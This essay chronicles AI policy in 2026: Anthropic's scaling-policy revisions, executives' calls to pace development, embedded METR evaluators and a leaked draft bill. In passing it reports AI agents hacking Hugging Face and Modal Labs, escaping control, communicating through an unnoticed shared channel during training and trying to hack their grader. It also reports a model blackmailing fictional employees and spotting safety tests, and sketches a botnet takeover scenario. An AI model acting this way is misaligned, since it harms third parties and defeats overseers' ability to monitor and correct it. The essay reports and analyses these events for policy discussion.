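Anthropic chooses the goals in its Roadmap, judges whether it has met them and decides what the public can read. Williams and Freund called this "grading its own homework". They suggested that Anthropic commit a minimum number of staff or amount of money to the goals, and require board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. The July version of the policy includes neither measure.

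Karnofsky accepted that nothing in the policy's text forces Anthropic to write good reports or set demanding goals. He was relying on employees who take safety seriously and on the public embarrassment of falling short. He hoped other companies would then feel pressure to match the quality of Anthropic's reports. Mowshowitz doubted that falling short of an aspiration would ever embarrass a company as much as breaking a commitment.

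The first results were inconclusive. On 2 April, five weeks after publishing the Roadmap, Anthropic announced that it had met two goals by launching its planned "moonshot" security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. These were useful steps, but launching a research project is much easier than making it succeed. Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which will be a better test.

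Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried about what would happen without fixed thresholds. In remarks to TIME that Mowshowitz quotes, he warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment causes alarm. Under the old policy, failures could be easy to identify. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had completed one round of tests three days late. That lapse did little harm, but a missed deadline is easier to detect than a failure to make a sufficiently strong argument.

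Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, so they saw the change as a smaller loss than others did. They also knew of no other frontier company that gave such structured explanations of its decisions to proceed. Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place. They still thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might make the same change without publishing similar reports.

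### What the next promise is worth

After Anthropic withdrew its best-known commitment, critics objected when it used the word "committed". Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic was "committed to doing as well or better" if all its competitors were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic could no longer use the word without qualification. When Thomas wrote that the company was committed to reporting on its internal models, Habryka suggested "intending" instead.

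Ruben Bloom, another critic, saw the revised policy as part of a pattern. He said Anthropic employees had reassured him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI abilities, then pointed to the RSP after it did. Whether Anthropic ever formally promised to stay behind the frontier is disputed, but Mowshowitz thought the company must have known that many people believed it had.

Karnofsky replied that rigid promises do harm when nobody understands a problem well enough to write good ones. He argued that they can force a company into expensive work that barely reduces the risk, and can cause a backlash that discredits safety work more broadly. He wanted company policies to be somewhat difficult to revise, and noted that this revision had taken about a year. He thought readers should judge a change on its merits and not assume that any loosening was bad.

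This is a good argument for making fewer promises, but it doesn't solve the problem the critics raised. If each revision is judged only on whether it seems sensible now, a promise gives outsiders no more assurance than the company's current opinion does. Thomas offered a more limited assurance, saying that Anthropic could be expected to follow its published policies while they were in force and that people should criticise it loudly when it didn't. That has some value, because outsiders can check whether the company publishes a Risk Report on time.

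One commenter asked why Karnofsky thought governments were nowhere near requiring pauses, when the EU's code of practice already tells developers to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. The code is weaker than it sounds because it leaves much of that judgement to the developers. But the question still raised a difficulty for Anthropic, because a law can bind a company that might otherwise change its mind, and Anthropic had just shown how easily a company can revise its own definition of acceptable risk.

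Williams and Freund argued that if the real obstacle was a lack of collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. I.M.J. McInnis, commenting on Karnofsky's post, went further and wanted Dario Amodei to say that a pause was possible and desirable, and to take back earlier statements that had made one seem absurd. A month before Anthropic rewrote its policy, Amodei had dismissed even a substantial slowdown. Karnofsky could fairly say that there was little political support for a slowdown, but Amodei had helped to discourage that support.

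A defender of the company answered that version 3.0 was itself a way to promote outside oversight, because Anthropic now published its risks and said what the whole industry should do about them. This is partly true, but a government reading the policy would also learn that Anthropic had declined to adopt some of those measures alone.

### The revisions from April to July

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) on 2 April, and three more versions followed. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of them all. The table compares the main changes with the public criticism described above.

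| Version | Change | Does it match a criticism? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | States that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require it | Partly. It makes clear that a pause is possible but does not promise one |
| 3.1 | Defines more precisely when AI is speeding up AI research | Yes. Readers had pointed out an ambiguity |
| 3.1 | No longer requires "separate internal reviewers" to comment on Risk Reports | No. Critics wanted more independent scrutiny |
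| 3.2 (29 April) | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review and approve the reviewers | Partly. Williams and Freund had complained that reviews were required too rarely |
| 3.3 (26 May) | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | No |
| 3.4 (8 July) | Requires Anthropic to disclose each cut in the public version of a Risk Report | Partly. Anthropic still decides what to cut |
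| 3.4 | Guarantees the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | No. Fewer employees may be able to check the public version |
| 3.4 | Narrows the threshold for AI research | No |

The changes to the research threshold matter most, because both promises to delay depend on that threshold. In version 3.0, doubling the rate of progress could have meant doubling either the improvement in AI systems or the productivity of the researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April. In its example, more computing power and better methods each make training three times as effective in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, so AI would have to help produce roughly an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) that year.

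Version 3.1 also added another way for Anthropic's models to reach the threshold, which is being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

In July Anthropic considered a case in which AI tools greatly accelerate research while other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, which it intended to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, when AI systems do the work of building more capable AI systems. The decision fits that purpose, since overall progress would not speed up. But it means that AI could do a large share of Anthropic's research without triggering either promise to delay.

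Anthropic said it would share the full reports less widely because the company was growing and some information was too sensitive for everyone with regular clearance to see. Those employees would still receive a version with minimal cuts. But the change weakened one of the policy's checks, because Anthropic relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version is misleading.

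### A full answer without a change of course

Anthropic's critics got much fuller answers than most critics of AI companies get. Karnofsky's post addressed many of their objections in advance, including the charge that Anthropic was encouraging a race to the bottom. Thomas admitted that he and his colleagues had overstated the promise. Sam Bowman, another employee, wrote that "we misjudged what the environment would look like at this point, which is sad."

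Anthropic explained its decision in these replies but did not reverse it. Kaplan denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn", though on pausing alone the term fairly describes the change from the 2023 policy to version 3.0. By the five checks, Anthropic did not act on the demand that it remain bound to stop.

There is a stronger case that Anthropic was responding to criticism when it clarified in April that it might still pause. The change addressed an earlier criticism, which Anthropic acknowledged by writing that "readers noted" the unclear language. But Anthropic gave nothing up by clarifying the wording, and said the change did not significantly alter the substance of the policy.

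The Trust's new powers are a more substantial concession, since the Trust can now order a review that Anthropic's managers would prefer to avoid. They came several weeks after Williams and Freund criticised the narrow conditions for review. But Anthropic did not credit any critic, and Karnofsky had already said in February that the requirement should ideally apply earlier and that he had lacked time to refine it. The criticism may have hastened a change that Anthropic was already considering. A review that the Trust requests can be private, in which case the public might never learn what the reviewer thought.

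The new requirement to disclose cuts made to Risk Reports is even weaker evidence, because Anthropic noted that its previous report had already met it. None of the four revisions made a pause compulsory where version 3.0 had left it optional.

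## AI company heads call for slower development (July to September 2026)

Anthropic's July policy required it to delay a model only in a few situations that depended on its competitors. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. Within nine hours the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had agreed with him. In January Amodei had dismissed even a substantial slowdown as "fundamentally untenable". Between January and September, OpenAI's agents attacked other companies, more than a thousand AI workers asked for a way to slow AI down, and an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned.

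### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and revealed that its agents had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, Axios reported. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare for what the models could now do.

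In August, it emerged that OpenAI had been training models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that it had discovered this only after the attack, according to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Many people became far more alarmed, because although one escape might have come from one badly secured test, a channel that went unnoticed for months suggested that OpenAI did not know what its models were doing during training.

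### The employees' letter and two from Congress

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. In their view, competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the technical or political tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools.

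The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* stresses that the letter asked for the option to pause or slow down later, and did not ask anyone to do so yet. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

Senior leaders also signed the letter, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. OpenAI's endorsement, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Some signers wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had also signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, wrote that the world had to coordinate "to slow down the race" to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted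 companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

On 10 August, Vermont senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, telling them to "stand by your words" and pause (Sanders, 2026). He pointed out that Anthropic and Meta had also reported models escaping their control, and quoted each company's past promise to stop if its models became too dangerous. Anthropic had made its promise in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026. Sanders also described the employees' letter as a call for "a pause button", which went further than the letter did.

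Casar (2026), a member of Congress, made a narrower request. He had asked Anthropic about its own security incidents, and on 2 September he told Amodei that its answers were "insufficient". Anthropic had not released the logs he wanted or told him how often models it used internally had acted outside their set limits in the past year.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on training new models, left Anthropic on 8 September and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his prediction that such systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources".

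Coxon described the two companies differently. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first. He also said executives expressed fear in private but used milder words with the press. He suggested the world might need "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

He had little to gain financially. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before his shares would have vested. But he had joined Anthropic only that summer and worked on making models more capable, not on studying their safety, so he was not especially well placed to report on the company's safety work.

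*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone at "greater than 10% within the next decade". Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". In its official statement, Anthropic said only that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards.

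Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, while Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had reached 6 million. paddo attributes the difference to the replies, in which senior people at the companies publicly confirmed Coxon's warning, as they had not done for earlier ones. That probably helped, but Coxon also resigned seven weeks after the public learned about Hugging Face. The Wall Street Journal had an interview with him ready 18 minutes before he posted, which some people took as a sign of a coordinated campaign. It is normal for someone resigning with a message to arrange newspaper coverage, and the arrangement has no bearing on whether his colleagues were telling the truth.

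### Amodei's plan to slow down

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He said he had changed his mind "over the last few months" and gave two reasons.

One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build the next generation. This is the start of recursive self-improvement, and he thought it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

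Amodei's other reason was the Hugging Face attack. By his account, a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similarly bad aims could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet. He did not treat the attack as OpenAI's problem alone, because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

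Pacing, in his sense, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means that companies take enough time to make their models safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

| Step | What would happen | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors with access close to an employee's would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models | Each company. Anthropic committed itself immediately and asked governments to make the others match it |
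| Coordination among democracies | Companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government support because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult |
| Global coordination | Democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments and find ways to verify them | The United States, its allies, and authoritarian states, above all China |

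The evaluators come first because nobody can trust a promise to slow down without a way to check it. This partly addresses Amodei's own objection from January that nobody could enforce a wider slowdown, but his objection about China remained. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, or projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. His second step therefore allows less slowing if that lead is shorter.

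### Musk, Altman and Hassabis agree

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the order of events on 12 September. Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk quoted it on X and wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman posted, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that the details needed work "but the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment."

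Only Altman's post included a promise. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea, and we will do the same" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Waiting would be a sacrifice if safety was the main reason, but companies postpone share sales for many reasons.

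Amodei sounded blunter on television than in his essay. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him as saying in an interview the next day, "For too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. Coxon had made a similar complaint about executives' public statements five days earlier.

### Did a pause make sense in 2023?

In his essay, Amodei links to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and says the idea of slowing down "made little sense back then" because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He says the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He argues that current models provide plenty of useful evidence about how AI goes wrong, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

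Extra time is more useful when researchers have something relevant to study, and a company that slows down too early may use that time on problems that later models don't have. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2023, saying that safety research needed the most capable models available.

The 2023 pause letter had already proposed uses for the time, including developing shared safety protocols and tracking computing power. None of this work required models capable of deception. In July 2026 Amodei signed a letter complaining that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI down. Those tools might have existed by then if governments and companies had started on them three years earlier. More time for public deliberation, which his essay says "is surely a good thing", would also have been good in 2023.

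The objection also doesn't explain his position in January 2026. By then he had described Claude blackmailing fictional employees and recognising safety tests, so researchers had plenty to study. He still rejected a slowdown, arguing that nobody could enforce it. His reason for refusing had changed since 2023, and by September neither reason kept him from supporting a slower pace.

Musk is the clearest case of someone who signed the 2023 letter and then responded to the essay. He endorsed the new plan, saying "Dario is right", but that does not show whether he had come to agree that the letter's plan was premature. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian in 2023 that a "race to the bottom" kept executives from stopping. Amodei now used the same phrase for the effect of commercial pressure on safety. He had moved closer to critics such as Tegmark on the cause of the problem,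 but he still rejected their remedy.

Some halt advocates thought the new plan was also inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) recalls his first reaction to the September essay. He had compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, but Häggström thought a driver who can't see the edge needs to stop. The comparison holds only if the driver can't learn where the edge is while moving. Amodei thinks careful work on current models can reveal it, and this is their main disagreement.

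### Amodei's reply to Coxon

"I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," Amodei told CNN on 13 September, as quoted by paddo. He had not been so friendly to outsiders who said similar things:

| Who | What they said or asked | Amodei's response |
|---|---|---|
| Signers of the pause letter, 2023 | Pause training for at least six months | Called a fixed-term or indefinite pause an "extreme position" |
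| Guido Reichstadter, hunger striker, 2025 | Explain what gives you the right to risk other people's lives | Still none in public nearly two weeks into the fast |
| Prominent "doomers", whom he did not name, January 2026 | Take drastic action against AI risk | Called their thinking "quasi-religious" |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | The companies are gambling with people's lives, and a temporary ban may be necessary | Agreed more than he disagreed |

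Amodei replied more warmly to Coxon than to Reichstadter, although they made nearly the same accusation. Coxon had worked on the models and had a huge audience. Hubinger, the head of Amodei's alignment science team, had also publicly taken Coxon's side, so Amodei could not dismiss Coxon without dismissing Hubinger too. These advantages may explain the warmer reply. The summer's events may also explain it, because Amodei had changed his view of the danger since he answered the others.

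Amodei's reply to Coxon was warm but conceded little. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, but Amodei's plan lets companies go on improving them. Coxon also thought that this final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", yet under Amodei's first step, Anthropic would still set its own pace while evaluators watched. paddo concludes that agreeing with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing", which is too harsh given the promise about evaluators. But Coxon, an insider, did no better than outside critics at persuading Amodei to support a halt. Amodei's second essay, at the end of November, still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

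### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, believed that Amodei meant what he wrote but objected to letting him design the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argued that all three proposals benefited Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic was then preparing its share sale and had just had two profitable quarters in a row.

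Karpf objected more specifically to the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks accept supervisors, he argued, because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. They would not be independent if Anthropic's own backers paid them, and if they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff at the next desk, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He thought the arrangement would look less like bank supervision than like Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's fraudulent accounts.

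Karpf exaggerated when he wrote that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself. In the essay, Amodei asks governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and says some coordination needs government support. But until governments act, Anthropic decides which evaluators to admit and on what terms, so Karpf's worry about independence applies fully to the terms Anthropic announced in October.

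The digital rights group Fight for the Future published *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), in which its director, Evan Greer, also accepted that the technology was dangerous but called the idea that industry leaders were best placed to write AI policy "horseshit". She wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected, and to avoid rules that hurt open-source models or entrenched the largest companies. Her group described the executives as calling for a "pause", a word Amodei had been careful to avoid.

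David Sacks, who had by then left the Trump administration, suspected the opposite problem, too much regulation. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the plan was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

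Sacks's dare was a reasonable test, because a company that slows down alone gives something up, while a rule that slows everyone equally can preserve the leader's advantage. Amodei writes in his essay that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the plan more attractive to other companies but weaker evidence of his sincerity. He could fairly reply that he wanted coordination because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one.

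Berkowitz suggests a political motive. With midterm elections 51 days away, members of Congress were begging the House speaker to keep the chamber in session to deal with AI, and Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. By volunteering to slow down, the companies might avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. They could have this motive without lying about the danger.

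### Critics, employees or incidents?

The company heads made two changes in September. They endorsed slower development, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. All the likely causes came before those changes, so timing alone cannot separate them. The checks on matching and acknowledgement are more useful:

| Possible cause | How well the changes match | What the company heads acknowledged |
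|---|---|---|
| Halt advocates | Poorly. They wanted development to stop | Amodei mentioned the 2023 pause letter and rejected it |
| Outside reform critics | Well on evaluators, since they had long asked for independent scrutiny. Casar wanted logs published, which Amodei's steps do not promise | Amodei named METR as a suitable evaluator |
| The employees' letter | Well. It asked for ways to coordinate a slower pace | Amodei signed it and used its name for his goal |
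| Coxon | Partly. Amodei shared his fears but not his suggested ban | Amodei said he mostly agreed |
| The Hugging Face attack | Well. Evaluators would report incidents and examine training | Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons, and Altman began talking about pacing soon afterwards |

The attack best explains OpenAI's change of view. Altman spoke about it in personal terms, and OpenAI paused training because of it. Amodei was influenced by both the attack and the faster progress he had seen since the summer, which fits none of these categories. Either might have led him to favour a slower pace, with or without a letter from staff.

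The employees' influence is harder to judge, because the most senior of them were also the people deciding. The letter can't have put much pressure on Amodei, who signed it. It showed each company that many people at its rivals were willing to slow down if everyone did, which may have made it safer to say so. Coxon probably affected the timing of the company heads' statements more than their content. His posts gave them a reason to speak that week, but Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", so the discussions there had probably begun before Coxon resigned.

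Halt advocates fail the match check here, as they usually do. They may still have helped through a radical flank effect, since a slower pace looks moderate beside a bill to outlaw the most advanced AI. Amodei's stated reasons don't include such pressure, but he would have had little reason to mention it.

Reform critics can more plausibly claim credit for the promise of evaluators. Outsiders had asked for independent checks on Anthropic since its first scaling policy, and complained again in February when the company required external review only in rare cases. The attack explains why Amodei made the promise in September, but years of these requests help explain why he chose outside scrutiny as the first step.

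A company that opens itself to evaluators gives up some secrecy and control over bad news, whereas endorsing a slower pace initially meant giving up almost nothing, because Amodei gave no figure for it until his second essay.

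## Outside evaluators, Anthropic's leaked bill and a public exchange with a critic (October 2026)

On 15 October 2026, less than five weeks after Dario Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators, Anthropic announced that six had started work. The next day, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to members of Congress. Safety advocates thought the bill would make dangerous models harder to stop. One of the angriest was Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier. Amodei answered him publicly and at length.

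### What METR may see and publish

The six evaluators work for the nonprofit METR. Anthropic gave them company equipment, a workspace and access to its internal tools, but kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the evaluators have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team and that Anthropic cannot veto their risk analyses.

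Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company did not just publish more itself. Some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can study this material and tell the public their conclusions. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked in July.

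Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how the redactions worked. The report examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

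Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since publishing better ways to automate AI research would undermine any attempt to slow that research down. But its scaling policy promises to delay only if a model speeds up research enough, and the redactions prevent outsiders from checking some of the evidence that matters most to that promise. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a summary harder to rely on.

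METR had been able to show more of its evidence in an earlier exercise. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR said that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That study concerned the danger from misaligned agents, which may be less commercially sensitive than the speed of research. Still, evaluators can learn much more from employee-like access while the public learns little more. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, but outsiders can't repeat an analysis without seeing the evidence.

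The arrangement therefore requires the public to trust METR. In September, Gyges (2026) concluded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also argued that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had.

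Social ties don't make METR's findings wrong, and METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, in one review, questioned the methods behind a Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was low. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and no law yet requires Anthropic to keep doing so.

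### OpenAI's agreements and the White House Accord

OpenAI had used outside testers since GPT-4, mostly to examine early versions of a model before release. For GPT-5, these testers looked at deception, long-range autonomy, hacking and planning laboratory work, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, and in mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four were METR; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models.

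Each of the four groups works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Four groups with different methods are less likely than one to miss a problem. Anthropic gave a single team broader access, which may help that team find problems that nobody thought to include in an agreement. Outside reviewers had already found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, and OpenAI then widened that monitoring.

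Between Altman's promise and these agreements, the White House asked for something similar. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

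Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to admit evaluators 17 days before the Accord, so the Accord does not explain their decision, though it may have made the promise harder to abandon. But a company could keep its pledge by hiring an auditor and still give that auditor far less access than METR has at Anthropic.

### The draft bill

Anthropic had been promoting a set of proposals called the Advanced AI Framework to federal and state lawmakers since June. The leaked draft turned them into a bill. A spokesperson confirmed it and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which relays Politico's report. Its main provisions were:

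- Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. They would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours.
- The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
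- No other agency or official could suspend a model.
- Federal law would override state AI laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not on child safety or civil rights.

The last provision would have overridden California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which Encode had helped to pass. It would also have covered laws like a bill Massachusetts senators were considering, which would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* had recently reported that the companies disagreed about that bill.

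Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. That bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, so the critics objected mainly to what Anthropic offered in exchange. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out how the bills differ and notes that Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, with no licence and no standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" as cheaply as possible. His concern is reasonable, since developers would choose and pay their own auditors.

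Calvin was more concerned about how a dangerous model could be stopped, and said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a judge, who would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge would hardly ignore that danger, because the department would have to prove it to win. But because the draft named only the harm an order might do, it would help the developer in a close case.

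The draft would also have taken powers from states. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it aimed to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably be harder to get a court order against a frontier model than under existing law. The Commerce Department could not later have written standards for evaluators or defined what counted as a safe model. Only Congress could have tightened the rules, which was an odd choice for a company that thought AI was advancing too fast for people to understand it.

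Hashim credited the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and the automation of AI research. He also suspected that Anthropic, which he described as the target of a "capricious executive branch", was mainly protecting itself. That would not make its caution unreasonable, because a government that can take a model off the market without a judge's approval can use that power to punish a company it dislikes, and requiring such approval is an ordinary protection. But that concern doesn't explain why the draft required no licence for evaluators.

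### Cimino's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics on X within three days of the leak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his post. Cimino said that lawmakers had wanted to see what the framework might look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices. The draft left out some things the company wanted, such as Amodei's ideas about pacing, which were so new that staff were still working out whether they could turn them into law.

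Cimino's biggest concession was on state laws. He said Congress should override them only with a very strong federal standard, and that any override should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". Anthropic would revise the draft to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company acknowledged its wording was "not precise enough". Cimino also said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation elsewhere.

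He was less willing to concede on blocking models. He thought the power to halt a model was substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard", though not one so demanding that the government could never use the power. He compared the procedure to the emergency powers that courts already have over dangerous workplaces and chemicals. He said Anthropic had taken the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them.

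Mowshowitz replied that the workplace comparison supported his own position, because American workplace safety law lets officials get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He thought the government should be able to act at least that quickly on AI, since some mistakes might be irreversible, and to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He accepted that officials might abuse such a power. But in his view they were already using it informally, as they had against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and a formal procedure that companies could quickly challenge would be an improvement.

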